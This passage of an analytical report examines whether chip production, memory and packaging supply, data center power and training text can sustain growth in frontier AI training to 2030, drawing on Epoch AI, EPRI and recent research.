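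Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Capacity thus grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), this expansion eased the packaging shortage during 2025, and memory became the bottleneck.

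One reason is that newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, $30 billion more than in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. However, their rising share of the world's HBM makes supply look slightly tighter than it is, because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers, who had bought heavily in late 2024.

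### The memory shortage

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the memory industry's history. He expected demand to exceed his company's capacity even beyond 2030 (TechCentral, *More bad news for memory prices*, 2026). In October the company said the shortage would last until 2030 and that it had sold all its HBM and DRAM (the standard working memory in computers) through 2029 (聯合新聞網, *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*, 2026). A year earlier, it had sold out only through 2026 (Jacobs, *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026*, 2025).

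A memory maker can be "sold out" before customers have signed for all its capacity. SK Hynix's long-term contracts, with 14 large customers, cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has sold all its 2027 production of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and its long-term contracts cover 60 to 70 percent of capacity, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

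Memory makers also have an interest in predicting shortages while they negotiate such contracts. The bank UBS expects the DRAM shortage to last at least until the second quarter of 2028, a much weaker claim than SK Hynix's. But SK Hynix's profits are hard to explain without real scarcity. Its operating profit in the third quarter was about 80 percent of revenue, up from about 47 percent a year earlier.

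More investment will not end the shortage quickly. Samsung says the next generations of HBM need larger dies and more metal layers, so each wafer yields less memory. The South Korean government plans to double the country's memory capacity within five years, or about 15 percent growth a year. A new $13 billion SK Hynix plant is not due to start until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

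HBM output can grow faster than total memory capacity for a while, because manufacturers can switch production lines from ordinary DRAM. In 2025 the HBM market grew about 1.9-fold by value, while the computing power of newly installed chips grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. Each dollar of HBM therefore supported about 40 percent more computing power than the year before. Even if that gain recurs every year, for new compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, HBM sales must rise 1.8-fold a year at constant prices, or about tenfold in four years. Manufacturers would have to switch a great deal of capacity away from ordinary DRAM, which is already affecting phone buyers. Samsung expects smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10 percent in 2026.

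### TSMC's expansion

TSMC's management said in October that demand for AI chips was still far above what the company could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). The shortage is greatest for its 3-nanometer process, which Nvidia's new Rubin chips use. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and building extra 3-nanometer plants in Taiwan, the United States and Japan. It also plans another in Tainan, Taiwan, with mass production in the first half of 2028. The second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and the Japanese plant in 2028. Capacity for the newer 2-nanometer process should more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網.

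An AI chip is finished about 16 weeks after TSMC makes its logic dies, so a plant that opens in early 2028 adds chips from the middle of that year. Until then, TSMC can help AI customers mainly by converting equipment and moving capacity away from phone chips.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its 2026 capex at $60 billion to $64 billion. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that analysts expect $75 billion on average for 2027 and that UBS expects $90 billion. Those forecasts imply growth of about 21 to 45 percent, after a year in which the hyperscalers' capex has risen by more than 80 percent. Still, TSMC is building and equipping about 20 plants at once, up from the four or five that used to be normal.

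Packaging looks like a less urgent constraint. TSMC still describes demand for CoWoS as strong, but it promises enough capacity and reports yields above 98 percent on its current large packages. The package it plans for 2028 would hold up to 20 stacks of HBM, which would add to demand for memory.

Memory is therefore probably still the most constrained part of the supply chain at the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and leading-edge wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. The October announcements are consistent with both expectations.

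### How much computing power manufacturers have sold

All these constraints affect the computing power of the chips that reach customers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that this computing power had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between products, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

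In January, Epoch AI estimated growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. The two figures are compatible because the January one includes the surge of 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold. A planner who used the January figure would have projected that surge forward after it had ended. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of all Nvidia chips in existence has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so the present rate is close to the longer trend.

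The surge also explains why growth in the world's total stock has slowed. If sales had followed exactly these rates, the stock would have grown nearly threefold in 2025 and about 2.6-fold in 2026, even with sales growing at the same speed in both years. Epoch AI found similar growth, with a tripling in 2025 and a latest estimate of 2.6-fold. The slowdown is therefore not evidence of a new production problem.

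Epoch AI has to infer most of these sales. Nvidia reports revenue by business segment rather than by chip, so Epoch AI assumes a mix of products and divides the revenue by estimated prices. It then converts chips into H100e by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit precision with the H100's. It counts one million of Google's TPU v7 chips, for example, as about 2.3 million H100e.

The assumed mix of chips matters most when an old and a new chip are on sale together. At 2025 prices, $10 billion buys about 385,000 H100s, while the same amount spent on Nvidia's GB300 buys about 2.3 times as much performance. An analyst who knew only Nvidia's revenue could therefore misjudge the performance sold by a factor of more than two, although the real uncertainty is smaller because Nvidia also gives some information about its products.

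By late 2025, the world's stock of AI chips had passed the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100s (15 million H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of it, but Google's share of new supply is rising. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Their total computing power rose even more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are faster. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, manufacturers are adding about 6 million H100e in an average quarter, and Google's third-quarter chips equaled roughly a third of that. Growth in a single quarter is not enough evidence to project that Google's supply will keep doubling.

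Amazon's chips are a much smaller part of the total. Estimated spending on its Trainium2 rose from $0.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $1.3 billion a year later, when buyers spent $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300. Because Amazon pays only manufacturing costs and its suppliers' margin, Trainium2 accounted for about 2 percent of that quarter's chip spending but supplied about 4 percent of the performance.

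### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent.

Price-performance rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over a longer period it has risen 32 percent a year (doubling about every two and a half years), which is close to the 30 percent used in the planning example above. Sustaining 49 percent a year until 2030 would require regular jumps as large as the one from Blackwell.

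Higher memory prices could make the next jump smaller. HBM made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a 50 percent rise in its price would raise that cost by almost a third. Nvidia could absorb some of the increase from its margin, but Google and Amazon, which pay close to cost, would bear most of it. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 shortage.

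### Demand for tokens

To compare supply with demand, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

Chips answer a request in two stages. They first process the whole prompt at once, which is limited mainly by their calculating speed. They then write the answer one token at a time, which is limited mainly by how fast they can read memory. For every new token, a rack of 72 chips has to read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from HBM. This takes about 0.9 milliseconds whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred, so operators process many requests together. But the rack also has to read each user's stored context, which is much larger when it includes a long document or codebase.

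After adjusting the model to match 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000. Demand might be anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, assuming that all software engineers who use AI daily use it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple.

Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and all providers together processed had been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand would catch up with a supply five times its size in a year and a half. For the longest prompts, supply might already be too small. The tenfold rate probably overstates the growth in demand for chips, though, because it counts tokens from small, cheap models the same as tokens from large ones.

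By August, long prompts and many-step tasks dominated traffic on commercial systems, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026). Newer chips suit this work especially well. Epoch AI found in November that the world's capacity for such agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. The new capacity measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. The compute figures therefore understate the growth in supply for the most demanding customers, but that supply has still grown only about half as fast as token use.

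Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage than token counts. Chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. Reports of unsold servers and falling rental prices around the start of December are evidence against a shortage. Memory makers have full order books, but most of those orders were placed before then, so they aren't conclusive.

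A shortage suggests that customers want AI, but it also makes the training trend harder to sustain. If a lab triples its compute while the share serving customers rises from 50 to 60 percent, the compute left for research and training grows only 2.4-fold. OpenAI's split shifted toward customers in 2025, though Anthropic's later shifted toward research and training. Rising rents also leave less for training. If prices rise 30 percent, tripling the budget buys only 2.3 times as much compute. Researchers add to the demand too. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

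### The 2030 estimate revisited

Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would limit the largest training run in 2030 to between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP, and production since 2024 allows a first check on that estimate. A run that follows the trend would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take almost 20 million H100e running for nine to ten months, or about 58 million running for 100 days. Starting from 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, the table shows the share of the world's chips such a run would need.

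| Growth in world stock per year | Stock at the start of 2030 | Share needed for a run of nine to ten months | Share needed for a run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 590 million H100e | 3% | 10% |
| 2× | 240 million H100e | 8% | 24% |
| 1.5× | 76 million H100e | 26% | 76% |

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one training run could use 26 percent of the world's chips. At that share, production would still be just sufficient for a long training run if its growth fell to 1.5 times a year. If growth stayed at 2.5 times a year, the same share would allow about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, in the upper part of the 2024 range.

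The weak point in this projection is the share of the world's chip supply that one training run uses. If a frontier run still uses 2.5 percent, as in 2025, and supply grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run in 2030 would reach about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, a little below the trend. If supply only doubles each year, that run would reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Chip production has therefore grown fast enough since 2024 to keep the 2030 run within reach, but if growth slowed sharply, a lab would have to give one model a much larger share of the world's supply to stay on trend.

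### Production figures to watch

If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5 times a year, it rises about 26 percent a quarter. The rough thresholds below mark where a planner should consider changing the assumed growth rate.

| Figure | Latest level | Sign of faster growth | Sign of a further slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | Up about 26% a quarter | Above 35% a quarter for a year | Below 19% a quarter for a year |
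| CoWoS capacity | Up 1.9× in 2025 | More than doubles each year | Grows less than 1.5× a year |
| HBM sales | Up 1.9× in 2025, by value | More than double at stable prices | Rise mainly because prices rise |
| TSMC's capex for 2027 | $60B to $64B in 2026 | Above $90B | Below $75B |

The upper threshold for chip sales corresponds to 3.3-fold growth a year and the lower one to twofold. Both need a full year of data, because the first Rubin sales could lift one or two quarters without a change in the underlying growth rate. TSMC's budget is the earliest indicator of chip supply at the end of the decade, since a plant it begins in 2027 is unlikely to produce many chips before 2030.

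## Whether power and sites can keep up

Companies that buy these chips also need buildings with enough electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power would be the tightest of the four limits on training in 2030. Companies have since built large data centers faster than two 2025 forecasts implied, but the largest sites they plan to open in 2028 are smaller than they would be if the recent pace continued.

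### From chips to gigawatts

A site's power needs depend on three quantities:

site power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) prepared with Epoch AI. Cooling and other building equipment add another 10 to 30 percent. Epoch AI uses a total figure of 1,700 watts per H100.

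The formula works fairly well for Colossus 1, which had about 200,000 chips in early 2025. It gives 140 MW for the chips alone, 280 MW for the servers that hold them, and about 340 MW for the whole site. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power, which excludes cooling, at 278 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the site's total requirement at about 300 MW. Companies often quote total power, which can be 20 to 40 percent higher than IT power.

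Newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 1.475 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, so it needs about 845 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with 1,390 at Colossus 1. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, needs about 1,270. It has 83 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 55 percent of its computing capacity, so comparing the two sites by power alone would understate the difference in computing capacity.

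For the largest training runs, EPRI turns growth in compute into growth in power like this:

power growth = compute growth / (run length growth × efficiency growth)

If compute grows fourfold a year while runs get 26 percent longer and hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient, the power needed grows about 2.3-fold a year. EPRI warns that these factors affect one another. A lab that gets more efficient chips may train a larger model instead of using less power, and a lab that can't lengthen its runs may accept slower growth in compute.

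### Forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW. If the run lasted only 72 days, as Llama's did, it would need about 17 GW.

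EPRI's forecast starts from about 100 MW in early 2025. It assumes that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent and training runs lengthen by 10 to 20 percent. EPRI samples from the uncertainty in each rate and estimates that power will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. The historical rate was about 2.2, and the forecast is higher mainly because EPRI expects run lengths to grow more slowly than before.

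Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. Each year, power needs had doubled and hardware costs had grown 1.9-fold. If those trends hold, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

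| Estimate for 2030 | What it measures | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Need of a run that follows the trend | 6 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Supply available at one campus | 1 to 5 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Supply available across several sites | 2 to 45 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | Need of the largest runs | 4 to 16 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Need of the leading supercomputer | 9 GW |

Epoch AI thought that a training run using a single local power supply was unlikely to exceed 10 GW by 2030, because that was close to the projected demand of all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility company, had said that 1 GW sites existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. OpenAI's lease on a planned 10 GW campus shows that developers are now planning larger sites, but the lease does not guarantee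 that the campus will have that much power by 2030.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of about 30 GW for AI in US data centers by 2030 already looks too low. In July 2026, Epoch AI compared the world's AI power use to New York State's, which peaks at about 31 GW. If three-quarters of that capacity is in the United States, as in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the country already has about 23 GW. A single training run using 26 percent of that, the share assumed in 2024, could draw about 6 GW today. But the power is spread over many sites, and most of it already serves customers or other research.

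### The largest sites

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The two rates imply that computing capacity per watt improved by about 40 percent a year.

Colossus 2 now holds both records, although it only recently regained the lead in power. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. That ranking also gives the planned size of the largest sites:

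| Site | Main users | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that a site in Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 and that Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. But Colossus 2 has grown since June to 1.475 million H100e, which is above the 1.1 million Epoch AI had projected for July and almost exactly on the seven-month trend. If the site reaches its planned power early in 2027 with similar chips, the record will rise to about 1.8 million.

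After that, the planned sites fall behind the trend. Hyperion would open about 30 percent below the trend line for computing capacity, and in Epoch AI's September analysis, the three power records due in 2028 were about half the size expected from the trend. In a separate fit that included the planned sites, growth after the break was 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because there are only six past records and five projected ones, and the power estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4.

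Slower growth in site size would not necessarily hold back training before mid-2028. Extrapolating backward from the 9 GW forecast by Pilz and colleagues suggests that the leading system needs about 0.75 GW now and will need 2.1 GW in May 2028. With cooling included, Colossus 2 already has at least 1.5 GW, and Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 2.7 GW by then. Slower growth could become a problem by mid-2030. If the capacity of the largest site grows 1.5-fold a year from Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size, it will reach about 6.4 GW by then, barely enough for Epoch AI's 6 GW run. At 2.3-fold a year, it will reach about 16 GW.

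Some sites are already running late. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during the year. In the latest figures, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have more than 1 GW of IT power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, probably passes 1 GW if cooling is included, but Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta fall short. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have a million H100e by October, but it has about 770,000, only slightly more than in May. New Carlisle reached its present size about four months later than Epoch AI projected. Epoch AI's dates for the largest sites can be off by three months, so some of these apparent delays may be estimation errors.

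Plans for sites not yet under construction deserve much more skepticism. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of proposed data centers above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that about 25 percent of the planned power will be in active use. That could be somewhat low, because a site that misses its target may still use some of its planned power. Even so, a utility that added up every announcement would greatly overestimate demand.

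### Electricity and connections

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity and produced 477 GW on average in 2023, so a 6 GW training run would need only about half a percent of the country's capacity. But a particular site can have no power to spare even when the country has enough overall, because power plants must cover the hours of highest demand, and lines and transformers must carry their output to the right place.

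A developer can build a data center on empty land in less than two years, but the power equipment it needs usually takes longer to arrive. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Before a plant can connect, the grid operator has to study its effect on the network and decide which upgrades it requires. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, could take up to two years to arrive. Developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a finished plant is of little use to a distant data center until the grid can carry its power.

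Many developers therefore want to generate power on site. At Colossus 1, xAI used gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection, according to EPRI. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest data centers proposed in the first half of 2026 would operate entirely off the grid, and that more proposals now combine a grid connection with on-site power. An off-grid site avoids the connection queue, but it needs its own fuel supply and spare generators.

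Building a data center beside an existing power plant is another option, though it can cause disputes over who pays for the grid. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. Few existing plants could support a much larger campus, because only about 27 US plants exceed 2.5 GW and other customers have already contracted for much of their output.

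Gas could power a large expansion of AI data centers if developers can get the equipment and pipelines. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. EPRI expects US AI data centers to need more than 50 GW in total by 2030, about two years of construction at that rate. But NextEra's chief executive has warned that pipelines could be an obstacle, and new gas plants would make it harder for Google, Microsoft and Amazon to keep their climate pledges.

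Data centers could also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. An operator could pause training, move customers' requests to another region, or switch to batteries and generators. A site that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1 percent of its computing time. EPRI recommends that grid planners take this flexibility into account. Such flexibility is harder to arrange at a site that mainly serves customers, who may need answers while the grid is under strain.

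Local opposition and new legislation are further obstacles, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026). Developers still proposed 84 new projects above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026, by the institute's count. North America's share of the planned power fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Developers that meet resistance in one place may be able to build elsewhere, but moving a project takes time.

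### Training across several sites

A lab that can't get enough power in one place could split a training run between sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and uses its part of every batch of training data to calculate how the parameters should change. The sites exchange and combine these changes, called gradients, and update their copies before the next batch begins.

The distance between data centers only loosely limits the size of a training run split across them. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber linking major US data centers. Each exchange of signals would take about 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times larger than the trend requires.

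The volume of data is a tighter limit. Sending the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model through one 51.2-terabit-per-second switch would take about five seconds per update, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But labs can install more switches and fiber. Epoch AI expected connections of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be achievable by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The extra fiber would be cheap compared with the chips.

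Labs have split training runs across data centers, but there is little public evidence that they now do this for their largest models. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and EPRI says companies have synchronized sites 15 to 50 miles apart. In June 2026, Epoch AI described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon and said companies had demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

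If training across several sites works at full scale, the size of the largest single site matters much less. OpenAI uses both Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, though it shares the second with Microsoft. The two sites together have about 1.8 million H100e, more than Colossus 2. A lab could also draw on several local grids instead of asking one utility for several gigawatts. But it would have to make the same chips available at every site at the same time, and a failure at one site could delay the others.

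### Whether money can buy faster power

Pilz and colleagues concluded that power would probably be the main constraint on larger systems, because the industry looked able to supply the chips and the money. A 9 GW site would need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, far more than any existing industrial facility uses. The main counterargument is that power costs little compared with the chips it runs, so AI companies can outbid other customers or pay for their own plants.

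Power costs much less than the chips it runs, according to Epoch AI's 2024 figures. An H100 cost about $30,000. Building enough gas generation to run it would cost $1,500 to $4,000, with the higher figure including carbon capture, and operating the plant would add about $2,000. The higher total, $6,000, is 20 percent of the chip's price. Epoch AI expected this share to rise to about 40 percent by 2030, because computing power per dollar is growing faster than computing power per watt. If power then cost twice as much as expected, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by about 29 percent.

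Waiting for power can cost a company more than buying expensive electricity. If chips deliver 30 to 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, the computing power of a $30,000 chip will cost $20,000 to $23,000 a year later. A company that leaves the chip idle for that year loses $7,000 to $10,000 of its value, more than the full $6,000 cost of powering it in Epoch AI's example. Paying for temporary generators, even inefficient ones, therefore makes sense if they bring a site into service a year sooner.

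Paying more does not immediately produce more transformers, and it cannot always shorten a permit process or overcome local opposition. Epoch AI thought expanding power beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort, however much companies were willing to spend. For a single run of 6 to 9 GW, power looks more likely to cause delays than to set a fixed limit, especially if labs can train across several sites.

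Data on idle equipment would best show whether power or chips are holding back growth. If power is the tighter limit, delivered chips will sit in storage, and data centers with a working power connection will rent at high prices. If chips are the tighter limit, buildings with power will stand empty until servers arrive. The memory shortage currently suggests that chips are the tighter limit, while the delays at Prometheus and New Carlisle could have either cause.

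It should soon be clear whether developers can return to the earlier pace after 2028, because a site due to open at the end of that year should be under construction by early 2027. If satellite images and permits still show nothing much larger than Fairwater Wisconsin by mid-2027, a planner should assume that the largest site will grow closer to 1.5-fold than 2.3-fold a year. A lab could still keep its largest run on trend by training across several sites, and a published frontier run that did so would be the clearest evidence that local power no longer limits the size of training runs.

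## Whether data and training time run out

A lab with the chips and power for a larger run still needs enough data, and it must finish training before newer chips and methods overtake the run. The stock of text on the web probably grows by no more than 10 percent a year, while frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

### How much text a larger run needs

Compute-efficient training needs more text as compute grows, because the 2022 scaling law recommends increasing the model and its training text in equal proportion. At 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 6ND becomes:

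D = √(20C / 6)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion training tokens for a model with 2.9 trillion parameters, and a run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 183 trillion for 9.1 trillion parameters. If compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of training text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year.

Leading models probably need more than this, because sparse designs are now dominant. In a sparse model, or mixture of experts, a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. This lets developers make a model much larger without using more compute per token, but each block learns from only part of the text.

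Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* how much more text such models need. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, he takes a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter from Meta's tests for Llama 3. He triples this ratio for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters per token and multiplies it by six for one that uses a thirtieth, based on a January 2025 study. The table applies the formula above to each ratio.

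| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 10^27 FLOP | Tokens for 10^28 FLOP | Tokens for 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2022 law | 20 | 58 trillion | 183 trillion | 816 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 tests | 40 | 82 trillion | 258 trillion | 1,155 trillion |
| Sparse, 1/8 active | 120 | 141 trillion | 447 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| Sparse, 1/30 active | 240 | 200 trillion | 632 trillion | 2,828 trillion |

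Tripling the ratio of training tokens to active parameters raises the total number of tokens needed by only about 73 percent, because the best sparse model for a given compute budget also has fewer active parameters. By Nesov's reading of the same study, sparser models match dense models trained with three to six times as much compute. A lab that runs short of text could use a denser model, but it would lose some of that gain.

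### The stock of human text

The best-known forecast of when the text will run out is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom. In compute-efficient training, compute rises with the square of the data, so the largest run the text could support would use about 260 times as much compute at the top of the range as at the bottom.

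Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments that roughly cancel out. They assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of the text would remain after developers removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and that training on the remaining text several times would be equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. This left an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, enough to train a dense model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest datasets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would match the stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

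By this estimate, human text alone would support only about a quarter of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that the compute trend implies for 2030. The usable share of text may also be smaller than the forecast's assumption. One strict filter that researchers use keeps only 2.4 percent of a 280-trillion-token collection of web pages, or less than 7 trillion tokens.

Datasets have so far grown at least as fast as the forecast. Growth of 2.4-fold from 10 trillion tokens would have given 24 trillion, but in 2025 Alibaba reported training Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. The comparison is loose because the companies' totals are not limited to human text from the public web.

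Labs have also paid for access to some text. By 2024, OpenAI had agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text but thought it could restrict books and reputable news, which may be worth more per token.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a limited stock of text is to train on it more than once. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and less than one over its much larger collection of web pages. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes repetition as standard practice. The usual rule of thumb, from 2023 experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, is that training on the same text for up to four passes works nearly as well as training on new text.

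Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly text loses value when it is repeated in training. For each model trained on repeated text, they worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single pass. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, five passes over a dataset are worth three times its size in fresh text.

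More passes can eventually make a model worse, because it memorizes the training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this to the scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is:

extra loss = P × R × N / U

R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a constant fitted to experiments. The penalty grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique text. Lovelace and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this law with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The predicted best setup was a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes under the original scaling law, and a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes under theirs. When they trained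 both, the larger model had clearly lower prediction error.

Researchers disagree about whether repetition will still work for very large models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that larger models gain less from repeated text, and calculated that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters. For a model with 2.9 trillion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that repetition would add at most about 12 percent to the text's value. Chai and Xiong, however, found that the useful number of passes hardly depends on model size if the dataset grows with the model. In that case, five passes would still triple the text's value.

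Neither result is a safe guide to frontier models. The 12 percent figure comes from applying a formula to a model nearly 5,000 times larger than any Qin and colleagues trained, and Chai and Xiong's largest model had only about 2 billion parameters. Chai and Xiong's method is more direct, because they estimate the value of repeated text from measured training runs. Qin and colleagues infer it from a fitted curve, so small errors in loss can become large errors in the estimated value.

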